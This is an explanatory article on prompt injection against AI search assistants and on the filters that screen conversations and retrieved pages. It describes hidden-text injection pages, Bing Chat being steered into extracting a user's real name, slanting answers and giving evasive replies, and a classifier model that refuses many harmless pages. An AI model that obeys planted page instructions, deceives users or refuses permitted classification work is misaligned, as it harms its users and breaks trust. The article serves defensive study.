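# How chat search assistants screen conversations and web pages for hidden instructions

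## How a search assistant reads the web, and why a page can steer it

A search assistant is a chat program, built on a language model, that looks up web pages and uses them to answer questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all do this when a question calls for current information. Strangers write these pages and can include instructions meant for the assistant rather than human readers, such as to praise a product or pass on something the user mentioned earlier. An assistant that follows such an instruction acts as if its user had typed it. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection.

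Companies that run search assistants respond partly with filters, which are rules or additional models that examine text and flag what looks like an attack. Some filters check the conversation and others check the web pages. The attacks a filter can catch depend on which text reaches the language model and in what form, so it helps to follow one question through the system.

### From the question to the answer

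Google's developer documentation for Gemini describes how the model judges whether a search could improve its answer, then writes one or more search queries itself. The user's own words may never reach the search engine. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant typically rewrites a question into targeted queries, reviews the first results and may then send narrower queries. It can also draw on facts saved from earlier chats when it rewrites the question. If a user once mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants can become a search for vegan restaurants in that city. The assistant may therefore already hold personal details about the user when it starts reading pages written by strangers.

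Next the assistant fetches pages. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, part of the developer documentation for Claude, describes how Claude searches, picks the most promising results, retrieves their full text and writes an answer from it. A web page arrives as code, with its words mixed in among layout commands and scripts, so many systems use a text extractor, a program that keeps the words and discards most of the rest. Anthropic puts an average page at about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and a research paper at about 125,000. The resident's question might be fifteen tokens, so people other than the user wrote nearly everything the model reads before it answers.

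In the last step, according to Microsoft's account of its own defences, the software joins the page text to the user's message and gives the combined text to the model. All the text the model gets at once is usually called the context. It contains the company's instructions, the conversation so far and the retrieved pages. The language model that receives the context and writes the answer is called the main model, to distinguish it from any filter around it.

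Products differ in how they read web pages. Adrian Saxton, who tests AI agents on a system he runs at home, reports in *The limits of Claude's web access* (2026) that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, uses a separate model call for most fetches. That call reads the page and passes on only its result, so the model that holds the tools never receives the raw text. Saxton takes this to be partly a security measure. The separate call still has to read the page, though, and can pass on a mistake in its summary. Some sites also bar the Claude bot that fetches pages for users, including 11 of the 35 mostly British sites whose access rules Saxton read in September 2026.

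### One sequence of text

A person who reads a council's website for an employer can easily tell the employer's request from the text on the site, because the two come from different places. In a search assistant's context, both are part of a single sequence of text.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) writes a model's input as x = s‖u, where s is trusted text from the developer, u is untrusted text, and ‖ means that u follows s. The model converts every token of x into a list of numbers, called an embedding, using the same conversion E for both parts. A function f then takes the whole sequence E(s‖u) and assigns a probability to each possible next action, such as writing a particular token or calling a tool. The developer knows which positions came from s and which from u, but the model has no guaranteed way to distinguish them, because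 after the conversion there is "no type tag, metadata, or immutable architectural feature" to mark the difference.

Older computer systems had the same weakness, and engineers could often fix it. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. A redesign in the 1980s fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form, has a similar fix. The programmer sets the command in advance, and the database treats whatever the visitor types only as content.

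Language models have no such second channel. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, with no internal categories for "instruction" and "data". In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison with SQL is therefore misleading, and that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

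Developers put markers around a retrieved page to show that it came from a tool, and they add warnings not to obey anything inside. These labels help, but they are more tokens in the same sequence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls them useful engineering practice that does "not create a hard security boundary". In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured what happens inside several models and found that they identify the speaker more by how the text sounds than by its label. A well-trained model will usually treat a page as something to read rather than obey, but nothing in its construction guarantees this.

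### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and tries to override the assistant's instructions, normally the company's rules, through the chat box. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that the assistant will read, such as a web page or an email. The user may then be what *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls "a benign victim", unaware that anyone else has added to the prompt.

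The second idea dates from early 2023, when companies began connecting chat programs to search engines. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) argued that an attacker could attack an assistant without access to it or to the victim's computer, by placing text where a search was likely to find it. Until then, researchers had assumed that an attacker would type to the model directly. Greshake and colleagues compared a model that processes retrieved text to a computer that runs a stranger's program, and they demonstrated the attack on systems that included Microsoft's Bing Chat.

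An injected page is a web page that contains instructions aimed at an AI system that reads it. The page need not be hostile. While assessing sources for his own search tool, Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, found a software vendor's documentation with an instruction for any AI reader to fetch an index file first. The instruction came from a third party and was probably helpful, but a filter still has to handle it.

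### Text that a person cannot see

Many injected pages look ordinary. A web page file contains both words and styling rules, and the styling can hide some of the words when a browser displays the page. A text extractor generally reads the words and ignores the styling, so text that is invisible on the screen comes out looking like any other sentence. In Saxton's tests, hidden text got through every extractor he tried.

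He followed this up with a planted page, which he tested on 15 September 2026 and wrote up in October. The page imitated a council's information on bin collections, with a subscription at £52 a year and a second bin at £40. Saxton added six instructions for AI readers, five hidden from human visitors and one visible. They included instructions to send private files to an outside address and to tell the user that the subscription was free. The extractor dropped two of the six because they were in parts of the file that it does not count as text. The other four reached the model as ordinary page text, just as the collection days did.

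Saxton then asked about the bins from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. All three gave the correct prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text, and did not act on them. When he checked the system afterwards, he found no new file, task, email or agent. This is a good result, but it comes from one page and one home system. Saxton declines to rely on it, because the next page will use different words and a refusal that the model chooses is "a behaviour, not a control".

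A test published three weeks later had the opposite result. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes giving an algebra quiz as a PDF to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and asking for worked answers. One version contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the printed page. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. The results probably differ because another algebra problem fits the user's request, whereas emailing files has nothing to do with bins. Hidden text that fits the task is harder for a model to recognise as foreign, and presumably harder for a filter too.

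For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) collected real injected pages and ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise web pages. About 70% of the injected text they found was in parts of the page that browsers do not display. When the models received a page as plain text, they complied with the injected instruction in up to 8% of trials, with smaller models at the top of that range. When the format kept the page's structure, they complied in 0.2% to 1.1% of trials. Extraction therefore removes some hidden instructions, as it did with two of Saxton's six, but it also removes the surroundings that might have exposed the rest. The low percentages come mostly from crude attacks, since a few dozen stock templates account for nearly all the cases in the collection, so they are little evidence of how often a patient attacker would succeed.

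### What an attacker can gain

A slanted answer is the mildest harm and, in a plain search assistant, the easiest to cause. In December 2024 the Guardian reported a test of ChatGPT's search tool in which invisible text on a page could override the page's negative reviews and produce a favourable assessment. ChatGPT has gone through several generations of models since, so the test doesn't show how the product behaves now. Greshake and colleagues listed subtler forms of slant, such as undisclosed advertising and the suppression of particular sources, and they observed a model running further searches for evidence to support the planted claim.

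Slanted answers are also hard to define as an attack. Microsoft points out that every page in the context is there to influence the answer, and it counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend. A shop that describes its own product as the best on the market also influences the answer, but an injected page does so with text written for the assistant instead of the human reader.

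An attacker may instead want the assistant to pass on a planted link to a scam site or malicious software. Greshake and colleagues expected that people who have learned to distrust phishing emails might still trust a search engine's output, especially when it sounds confident and includes citations.

Private data can also leak. The assistant may have access to the chat history, saved memories or documents the user has shared, and an attacker can inject an instruction to collect some of this and send it out, for example in a link in the answer or through a tool the assistant can call. Microsoft describes this as one of the most widely demonstrated effects of indirect injection. Anthropic gives developers a similar warning about its fetch tool and advises them to use it only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive information.

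The last harm, an unwanted action, is possible only if the assistant can do more than search and write. If it has access to an email account, for example, an attacker can try to make it send messages to the user's colleagues from the user's own address. Search assistants are starting to gain the ability to act. OpenAI now lets ChatGPT fill in a user's name and email address on some restaurant booking forms, with permission.

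### Two places for a filter, and three ways to score it

A conversation filter checks what the user types and what the assistant replies, so it is well placed to catch direct injection. It has much less to work with against indirect injection, because the injected instructions are on the web page and appear in neither the user's message nor the assistant's reply. The resident's question about bins is harmless, and a reply that the subscription costs nothing would look like any other reply about bins.

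The other place is between the page and the main model, where a page filter checks retrieved content for instructions aimed at the assistant before the model acts on it. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that some systems did not apply their input filters to retrieved text. Microsoft now sells a classifier, Prompt Shields, that checks external content and also detects other kinds of unwanted input.

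Any such filter misses some injected pages and flags some harmless ones. Suppose an assistant fetches four injected pages and six harmless ones, and the page filter flags three of the injected pages and one of the harmless ones. Testers would count one mistake of each kind.

- The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of injected pages that the filter flags: 3 out of 4, or 75%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless pages that the filter flags: 1 out of 6, or about 17%.
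- The attack success rate is the share of attempted injections that make the assistant do what the attacker wanted. If the system withholds every flagged page, only one injected page reaches the main model. Should the model obey it, the rate is 1 out of 4, or 25%. Should the model ignore it, the rate is zero.

The first two figures describe the filter alone, while the attack success rate describes the filter and the main model together. A system whose filter has a mediocre detection rate can still have a very low attack success rate if the main model doesn't follow most of the injected instructions that get through. The reverse can also happen, if the few pages the filter misses are the ones the model is most likely to follow. The proportion of four injected pages in ten was chosen for easy arithmetic. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed fewer than 10,000 injected pages in a crawl of 1.2 billion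 web addresses.

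## Filters on the conversation: Bing Chat in 2023 and what followed

A conversation filter checks the user's message before it reaches the main model, then checks the model's reply. The second check can lag behind the text on the screen, so half an answer can appear and then vanish. Users of Bing Chat, the assistant Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023, saw this happen. Journalists and researchers recorded it, and Microsoft later published a partial account of its filters. The product has changed a great deal since, but few companies' filters are as well documented publicly.

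### One exchange, two checks

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes how Azure OpenAI, a service that other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models, screens a user's message. Classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, grade the message as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. An optional classifier gives a yes-or-no result for whether the user is trying to make the model break its rules. If a grade reaches a level that the settings block, the service returns an error instead of an answer.

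If the message passes, the main model starts to write a reply. Most chat products stream the reply, showing the words as the model produces them, so that users don't have to wait for the full answer. The classifiers check the reply in segments. When they flag one, the service stops the stream and marks the reply as filtered. The company that built the product can then leave the unfinished text on the screen or replace it with a stock message, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat.

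### Bing Chat's first weeks

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. The next day Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, used direct prompt injection to obtain the hidden instructions Microsoft had given the assistant, which Microsoft later confirmed were genuine. By Friday, 10 February, his request no longer worked. Liu told Ars Technica that he would be surprised if Microsoft had done more than slightly adjust a content filter (*AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack*, 2023). He then obtained the instructions again by another method.

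The fullest record of the filter on replies is *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), a New York Times columnist's annotated transcript of his two-hour conversation with the assistant the following week. When Roose asked the assistant to imagine destructive acts, it wrote a list that included hacking and propaganda. The list then vanished, and a stock message appeared that declined the topic and pointed him to bing.com. When he reworded the request, a similar list stayed on the screen. At least two more replies disappeared later in the conversation.

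Roose asked the assistant which line had triggered one of the deletions, and it said it didn't know. It had attributed an earlier deletion to feeling uncomfortable. Neither answer is evidence about the filter, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its own behaviour even if it has no information about a check that runs outside it. Roose wrote only that Microsoft's safety filter "appeared to kick in".

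No filter stopped the strange replies in other parts of the conversation. For much of the second hour the assistant produced declarations of love and repeated claims that Roose was unhappily married. Other testers reported hostile or bizarre replies. On 17 February, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a blunter measure than filtering, a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, with the context cleared. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

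A turn limit applies regardless of what anyone has written, so it isn't a filter. But clearing the context at the limit removes whatever has been steering the model, including things that no classifier would have detected. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* pointed out that the five-turn limit also made it harder for users to work around the assistant's rules through a long series of messages. Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day within the week. In March, Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session* reported limits of 10 and 120.

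Bing Chat also began to end conversations when certain subjects came up. South China Morning Post's *Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings* (2023), a Bloomberg report, describes a reporter who thanked the assistant for being cheerful. The assistant suggested follow-up questions, including one about how it felt about being a search engine. When the reporter clicked on that question, the assistant declined to continue the conversation, and the next message got several blank responses. Mentions of "Sydney", Microsoft's internal name for the assistant, had a similar effect.

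Microsoft commented only that it would keep adjusting its "techniques and limits". In April Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, wrote on Twitter that an update had cut the worst category of conversations ended for no obvious reason by more than a factor of three (Search Engine Roundtable, 2023). That was an admission that false alarms had been a problem, but he gave no starting figure, so how common they were before or after the update is unclear.

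### What Microsoft disclosed

According to Microsoft's *The new Bing*, published in April 2023, classifiers looked for potentially harmful content in search queries, chat prompts and generated responses. When they flagged something, the system could withhold the reply, divert the user to another topic or send the user to ordinary search. The stock messages in Roose's transcript, which pointed him to bing.com, fit this description well.

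Microsoft's account is less clear about the search results that went to the main model. The company designed additional classifiers for prompts and for the new chat features. It says Bing's content filters also applied to search results, but its examples of what they were for, such as violence, hate speech and inaccurate information, don't include instructions aimed at the assistant. If a page about bin collections includes an instruction for an AI reader to ask for the user's name, a filter for harmful content would be unlikely to flag it, because the page contains nothing violent or hateful.

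According to Microsoft, staff wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, a program played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the resulting conversations. GPT-4 followed guidelines that Microsoft had adjusted until the labels largely agreed with those of human reviewers. Microsoft used the labels to calculate how well the system avoided harmful content, and it had a separate measure for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model drop its rules. It did not publish the scores or explain what made the system end a session rather than withhold a single reply. Microsoft (2024) updated the account the following February, after renaming the product Copilot in Bing, but left the description of the classifiers almost unchanged.

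### The same kind of text, typed and on a page

Before Bing Chat existed, Greshake and colleagues built mock assistants to study indirect prompt injection. Access to Bing Chat let them try the attack on a working product, though they couldn't inspect its internal workings. A feature of Microsoft's Edge browser let them avoid planting instructions on the public web, where a stranger's assistant might find them. Edge could show Bing Chat in a sidebar and, if the user switched the feature on, the assistant could read the page open in the main window and answer questions about it.

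The researchers wrote web pages, stored them on their own computers and hid instructions in parts the browser doesn't display. They then opened a page and started a chat in the sidebar, acting as ordinary users. Kai Greshake said in Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* that Bing took in some content from the current tab when the sidebar conversation began. The user didn't have to paste anything or mention the page.

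In one session, the planted text gave the assistant the goal of finding out the user's real name. A researcher asked about the next day's weather, and the assistant answered, then asked friendly questions about the researcher's plans and work. When the researcher claimed to be a journalist, the assistant asked whether they wrote under a pen name or their real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link with a special code supposedly generated from that name. The planted text included the goal and an instruction to be discreet, but none of these tactics.

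Other tests tried to manipulate the assistant's answers. It gave wrong summaries of search results, slanted its answers towards a political persona and denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. When a page contained an instruction to leave out the New York Times, the assistant cited an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge to support the claim that the paper had lost its credibility. The researchers found that attacks often worked in more than one of Bing Chat's three modes (creative, balanced and precise).

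In tests, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak prompt into the chat box, but it followed the same kind of text when it came from a web page. If the assistant then wrote a reply that plainly broke the rules, such as an answer to a question about making a bomb, the reply disappeared partway through. The assistant still stayed in its altered character when the user asked another question. In most of the tests, the planted instructions continued to affect the assistant for the rest of the session.

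Greshake and colleagues concluded that Bing Chat seemed to filter the user's input and the chatbot's output, but not text from outside sources. This is the simplest explanation of what they saw, and it fits Microsoft's later account, but it is still an inference. Microsoft might have checked pages with a weaker filter, or the main model might have been trained to treat typed prompts with more suspicion. An outside tester couldn't distinguish these explanations, because the session would end the same way in either case.

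Greshake and colleagues report no success rates. They explain that a fair measurement would have to test many prompts and topics, and record how often a user's question triggers the planted text and how consistently the assistant follows it over several turns. They left that to later work and published examples and screenshots instead. They add that their prompts were easy to write and often worked on the first attempt, which suggests Bing Chat was not hard to steer in early 2023.

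The researchers also supplied the page themselves, so they did not test whether an injected page would rank high enough in a real search for the assistant to read it. They thought the attack would also work on retrieved pages, and pointed to people who had put instructions for Bing Chat on their personal sites. Microsoft told Vice that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge. Because the tests show only what was possible in one product over a few months, they can't establish how its successors behave today.

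### Why deleting a reply may not be enough

The most interesting finding for filter designers is that Bing Chat's behaviour stayed altered after a reply was deleted. Greshake and colleagues report this without proving a cause. The likeliest explanation is based on how a chat program assembles its context, but it is an inference because Microsoft never published that part of Bing Chat's design.

Write s for the company's instructions, p for the page, q₁ for the user's first question and r₁ for the reply. As before, ‖ means that one piece of text follows another. To produce the first reply, the model receives

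s ‖ p ‖ q₁

and for the second question, q₂, it receives something like

s ‖ p ‖ q₁ ‖ r₁ ‖ q₂.

Suppose the filter flags r₁ and the software deletes it from both the screen and the context. The model then receives s ‖ p ‖ q₁ ‖ q₂, perhaps with a stock message in place of r₁. The injected page, p, is still in the context. If it caused the first bad reply, it can cause another, and the next one may look harmless enough to pass the filter.

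Greshake's comment to Vice supports this. He said that the injection stayed active until the user had cleared the conversation and no longer had the page open. Clearing the chat alone would not help if the sidebar read the same page again. For the same reason, Microsoft's turn limit, though useful against long conversations, would have stopped an injected page in an open tab only briefly.

Another possible cause is the model's own earlier replies, which also form part of the context. A model that has already written several messages in an altered character may continue in it. Greshake and colleagues suspected something like this when Bing Chat misrepresented an article that it summarised correctly in a fresh conversation, but they could not tell whether the original instruction or the conversation that followed was responsible.

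Roose's transcript contains a small clue about what happened to the deleted text. One deleted reply had described how the assistant might get confidential information out of bank and power plant employees. When Roose asked it to repeat the answer within its rules, the assistant claimed it had never said how it would do this. The software may have removed the reply from the context, or the model may have given a false or evasive answer, as it often did that evening. If the text was gone, that would strengthen the case that the page, rather than the deleted reply, kept the altered behaviour going in Greshake and colleagues' tests.

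Anthropic's current documentation, *Handle streaming refusals*, tells developers that when a classifier stops a reply from Claude, they must reset the context before the conversation can continue. They can remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the whole history. Otherwise, the refusals continue. The system keeps refusing rather than misbehaving as Bing Chat did, but in both cases the text that caused the problem is still in the context when the next question arrives. Finding the text to remove is easier when the user has just typed it than when it came from one of several web pages.

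### Hold the text back, or take it back

A company that streams replies can hold each piece of text until the filter has checked it, which slows the answer, or show the text immediately and withdraw it if the filter flags it. Microsoft offers its Azure customers both options, and its *Content streaming* openly describes the drawbacks of each.

In the default mode, the service holds each section of the reply in a buffer and releases it only if it passes the filter, so the user sees the answer arrive in blocks. In the other mode, which Microsoft calls the asynchronous filter, the user gets the words as soon as the model writes them, while the filter runs alongside. If the filter finds a violation, the service stops the stream and sends a signal. Microsoft promises this signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or around 170 English words, which is longer than many complete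 answers from a search assistant.

Microsoft's own example shows how far the filter can lag behind the model. A user asks for the lyrics of a Beatles song, and the model begins to recite them. The filter flags a stretch of 991 characters only after the service has sent it. Microsoft strongly recommends that developers respond to such signals, for instance by removing the text from the user's screen. The service can't remove it because the developer's product controls the screen, so the text stays there if the developer ignores the signal.

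Removal also comes too late for anything the user has already read or acted on. This hardly matters for a song lyric, but if an injected page has led the assistant to recommend a scam site, the user may have clicked the link before the filter flags it. Microsoft therefore recommends the default mode for products such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests the asynchronous filter for internal programming tools and creative writing.

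Developers are still strongly tempted to use the asynchronous filter because it is faster. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a toolkit used to build chat products, passes on users' advice to switch to the asynchronous filter when answers arrive slowly and in blocks, and treats this as a performance setting. Microsoft first planned to offer the feature only to customers approved to modify their content filters. It is now open to all Azure customers, though the buffered mode remains the default.

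Amazon uses much the same arrangement for Bedrock, its service for building on language models. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes a default mode, which holds back one or more chunks of the reply until the scan is complete, and an alternative asynchronous mode. AWS says the default is more accurate but adds delay. Neither company's documentation gives a detection rate for the two modes, so developers can easily measure how much faster the asynchronous mode is but must largely trust the companies about how much safety it gives up.

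Azure's filter can also fail without an attack. If it is down or can't finish in time, Microsoft lets the request complete without it. The reply looks normal, and only an error message in the accompanying data shows that the filter didn't check it. Microsoft advises developers to look for that message. This choice keeps products running during a fault, but it lets unfiltered replies reach users of any product whose developer missed the advice.

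### From two checkpoints to four

Better timing would not have closed the gap that Greshake and colleagues found, because the planted text would still have reached the main model.

Microsoft's newer tools for developers check more than the conversation. In Foundry, its platform for building AI products, a filter can act at four points: the user's input, the assistant's call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checkpoints, which Microsoft still labels as previews, are for agents, meaning assistants that can use tools to carry out tasks. Microsoft says it added these checkpoints because filters applied only to the model can leave an agent's tools exposed to attack.

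When an agent uses a search tool, the web page arrives in the tool's response, so a filter on that response screens the page. Microsoft classes injected instructions as indirect attacks, a separate category that Prompt Shields covers. For this category, Microsoft's filter documentation requires developers to mark outside documents as documents in the prompt, so the filter depends on developers to keep track of where each piece of text came from.

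## How a page filter is built and trained

A page filter should examine only text from outside sources, so the software must first identify that text. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes a design from the search company Perplexity for AI browsers, which read and operate web pages on a user's behalf. Developers mark every tool that could return outside content, such as one that opens web pages or reads email, but not tools that only do calculations. Each time the assistant uses a marked tool, the software sends the result to a filter, also called BrowseSafe. The filter runs while the main model plans its next step, so the user experiences less delay.

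The filter takes the page in some form, splits it if it is long, scores each piece and compares the highest score with a threshold. Companies handle each of these steps differently, which affects what the filter can catch.

### What the filter reads

A filter can receive a page as raw HTML (the code a browser turns into a page), extracted text, or a screenshot. BrowseSafe reads raw HTML. Zhang and colleagues first remove any summary that another AI model has added, because a summary can leave out the sentence the filter needs to catch.

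Raw HTML keeps clues that a text extractor removes, such as styling that makes a sentence invisible. *BrowseSafe*, Perplexity's page of notes for developers who want to use the model, recommends the full HTML and warns that extracted text may give worse results. But a filter that reads raw HTML can flag text that would never reach the main model. It might flag Saxton's page about bin collections only because of the two instructions that the extractor dropped. A filter that reads the extracted text would examine exactly what the main model receives, but with fewer clues.

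In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a page's form matters. They prepared every page as HTML, as a screenshot and in two simpler text versions, and checked that the injected instructions survived in all four. One text version was Markdown, which keeps the words and marks headings and links with simple symbols. The other was the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers.

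Their own detector classified 98.3% of the pages correctly from the HTML, compared with about 93% from either of the simpler versions. GPT-OSS 20B, a general model from OpenAI, caught 74% of the attacks using the version of the page on which it did best, and 88% when a flag on any one of the HTML, the Markdown or the accessibility tree counted. Running a filter on several versions of a page catches more attacks, but it also takes more computing and gives the filter more chances to flag a harmless page by mistake.

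### Pieces, scores and a threshold

BrowseSafe can take in up to 16,384 tokens at once. The software splits longer pages into pieces that don't overlap and scores them all at the same time, so a cut can fall in the middle of an injected instruction. The newer detector in *BrowseSafe++* reduces this problem by using overlapping pieces of 512 tokens. Neither method helps when an attack makes sense only when distant parts of the page are read together, a case Zhang and colleagues leave to future research.

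Developers who use Microsoft's Prompt Shields have to split long documents themselves. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, documentation for the 2024 preview, limits each request to 10,000 characters of documents, and TrueFoundry, whose software connects to the service, still lists the same limit. By Anthropic's length estimates, an average web page is 2,500 tokens, or roughly 10,000 characters of English, so it just about fits in one request, while a research paper would need about 50.

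Call the page x, its pieces w₁ to wₙ, the score of a piece f(w), and the threshold t. The rule is then:

S(x) = max{ f(w₁), f(w₂), …, f(wₙ) }

flag the page if S(x) > t

Zhang and colleagues call this an "OR" rule because the filter flags the whole page if it flags the first piece, or the second, or any other.

Suppose a filter splits the council's page on bin collections into four pieces. The collection days score 0.03, the prices 0.12, the contact details 0.05, and a footer with an instruction to ask for the user's name 0.91. The filter uses the highest score, so with a threshold of 0.80 it flags the page. If it used the average, the page would score only 0.28 and pass, and an attacker could lower the average further by adding more harmless text. Suppose also that a harmless page on recycling has a piece that scores 0.35 because it includes advice to ignore last year's leaflet. A threshold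 of 0.80 flags only the first page, 0.30 flags both, and 0.95 flags neither.

Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely on long pages, because every extra piece is another chance for a mistake. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless piece in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, a page of five pieces has about a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. A research paper of 125,000 tokens, cut into 245 pieces of up to 512 tokens, has about a 22% chance. Real mistakes tend to cluster on certain pages, so the increase would probably be smaller, but a company still needs to choose its threshold using whole pages, including long ones.

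Developers usually decide how many false alarms they can tolerate and set the threshold accordingly. Zhang and colleagues aimed for a false alarm rate of 1%, though their published test scores imply one nearer 1.7%. They suggest that a product that handles flags smoothly could accept 5% or even 10% to catch more attacks.

*BrowseSafe++* reports results for the same model at two thresholds. On Markdown pages, the stricter threshold cut the false alarm rate from 7.4% to 0.9%, but the scores imply that the detection rate also fell, from about 94% to 84%. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

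### Patterns, trained classifiers and general models

The simplest way to score a piece is with a fixed pattern, a rule that matches particular words or arrangements of characters. A pattern needs very little computing, and an engineer can see why it matched. Perplexity's browser agent uses 25 patterns alongside a classifier. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes patterns as a way to make "point fixes" against immediate threats, because changing a setting is faster than retraining a model. But a pattern can miss a reworded instruction, and it can flag a news article that only quotes an attack.

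A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise wording that nobody has written a rule for. Some classifiers are tiny. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and takes 0.19 seconds to run on an ordinary processor. It caught only about a fifth of the attacks in the BrowseSafe tests, but Zhang and colleagues think it might suit narrow uses if a developer trained it further.

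BrowseSafe is much larger, with about 30 billion parameters, though it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. It is based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Zhang and colleagues trained it to read HTML and answer with a single token, "yes" or "no". The newer *BrowseSafe++* detector has just 0.8 billion parameters. Any such classifier depends on its training examples, so it may give a low score to an attack that looks unlike all of them.

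A company can also skip the training and ask a general language model to judge the page. The company writes a policy defining what counts as an injection, which it can change without collecting new examples. However, general models can be slower. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically took 23 to 36 seconds per page, depending on its settings, and GPT-5 took about two seconds, while BrowseSafe took less than one.

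Newer models are still expensive to use as judges. *BrowseSafe++* estimates that checking 1,000 pages costs between $18.95 and $180.61 with leading general models, and about $0.18 with its own small detector on a rented processor. If an assistant reads ten pages to answer a question, the check would add between 19 cents and $1.81 with a general model, and about a fifth of a cent with the detector.

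Many general models also return only a verdict, so the company has no reliable score to set a threshold on. They sometimes refuse to classify a page, too. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 42% of the injected HTML pages in the *BrowseSafe++* tests and 18% of the clean ones. A company could treat each refusal as a flag, but at that rate it would withhold nearly one clean page in five, in addition to any the model wrongly flagged. And because a general model reads the injected text as part of its input, hidden instructions could in principle mislead it just as they could the main model it is supposed to protect.

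After finding that general models performed better on some unfamiliar material, Zhang and colleagues proposed combining the trained classifier with a slower reasoning model. The classifier would handle most pages and pass borderline cases to the reasoning model, whose results would help the company discover new attacks and train the classifier on them.

Perplexity has an interest in these comparisons because it developed the detectors that performed best. It also trained them on pages from the same collections as the test pages, an advantage the general models didn't have. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the rival models would match or beat BrowseSafe with the same training. The differences in speed and price are harder to dismiss, because they come mostly from the models' size and how much text they write before answering.

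### Detectors that use the main model's internal activity

All the filters so far examine the text itself. Another approach is to run the text through the main model and measure its activations, the long list of numbers that each layer computes for every token. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) found in *Get my drift?* that these numbers change in a recognisable way when a retrieved document contains an instruction. Their detector, TaskTracker, came mainly from researchers at Microsoft.

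TaskTracker takes two measurements. It records the activations at the last token after the model has read only the user's request, and again after the model has read the request and the document. Writing h for the activations at a chosen layer, it computes

Δ = h(request and document) − h(request)

and gives Δ to a simple classifier, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the document only supplies information, the model's representation of its task should change little. An injected instruction adds a second task, and the classifier learns what that addition looks like. The researchers strengthened the signal by asking the model, at the end of the text, to list the requests it was about to carry out. They took the measurement before it wrote a word of the list, so a misleading answer couldn't affect the result.

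To train the classifier, Abdelnabi and colleagues inserted unrelated tasks into paragraphs from sources such as Wikipedia. They deliberately left jailbreaks and malicious instructions out of the training data, then included both in the test data. They report AUC, the chance that a random injected example scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On their own test set, TaskTracker scored 0.996, against 0.988 for Prompt Shields and 0.974 for an earlier version of Prompt Guard.

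In one smaller test, the injected question was about the same paragraph as the user's question, like the hidden algebra problem in Howard's quiz, and TaskTracker still detected it almost perfectly. In another, the clean documents contained the same questions as the documents with injections, but phrased as a natural part of the text. The detector barely distinguished the two kinds of document using the model's early layers, with an AUC of about 0.6, but reached 0.997 using later layers. This suggests that it was detecting whether the model treated a sentence as an instruction, not merely whether a question was present.

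TaskTracker did less well on a private Microsoft collection of about 13,000 examples, which included very long documents, several languages and material from email and other tools. Its AUC was 0.934, compared with 0.959 for Microsoft's own classifier, and it overtook that classifier only after the researchers retrained it on similar examples. AUC doesn't measure how many false alarms the detector would produce at a threshold that a company could use.

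Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, use internal activity in a detector called AEGIS, which needs no "before" measurement. It looks for a direction in the activations that separates instructions from ordinary text. If μᵢ is the average activation for instructions, μₖ the average for ordinary text, and Σᵢ a table of how instructions vary among themselves, the direction is

w ∝ Σᵢ⁻¹(μᵢ − μₖ)

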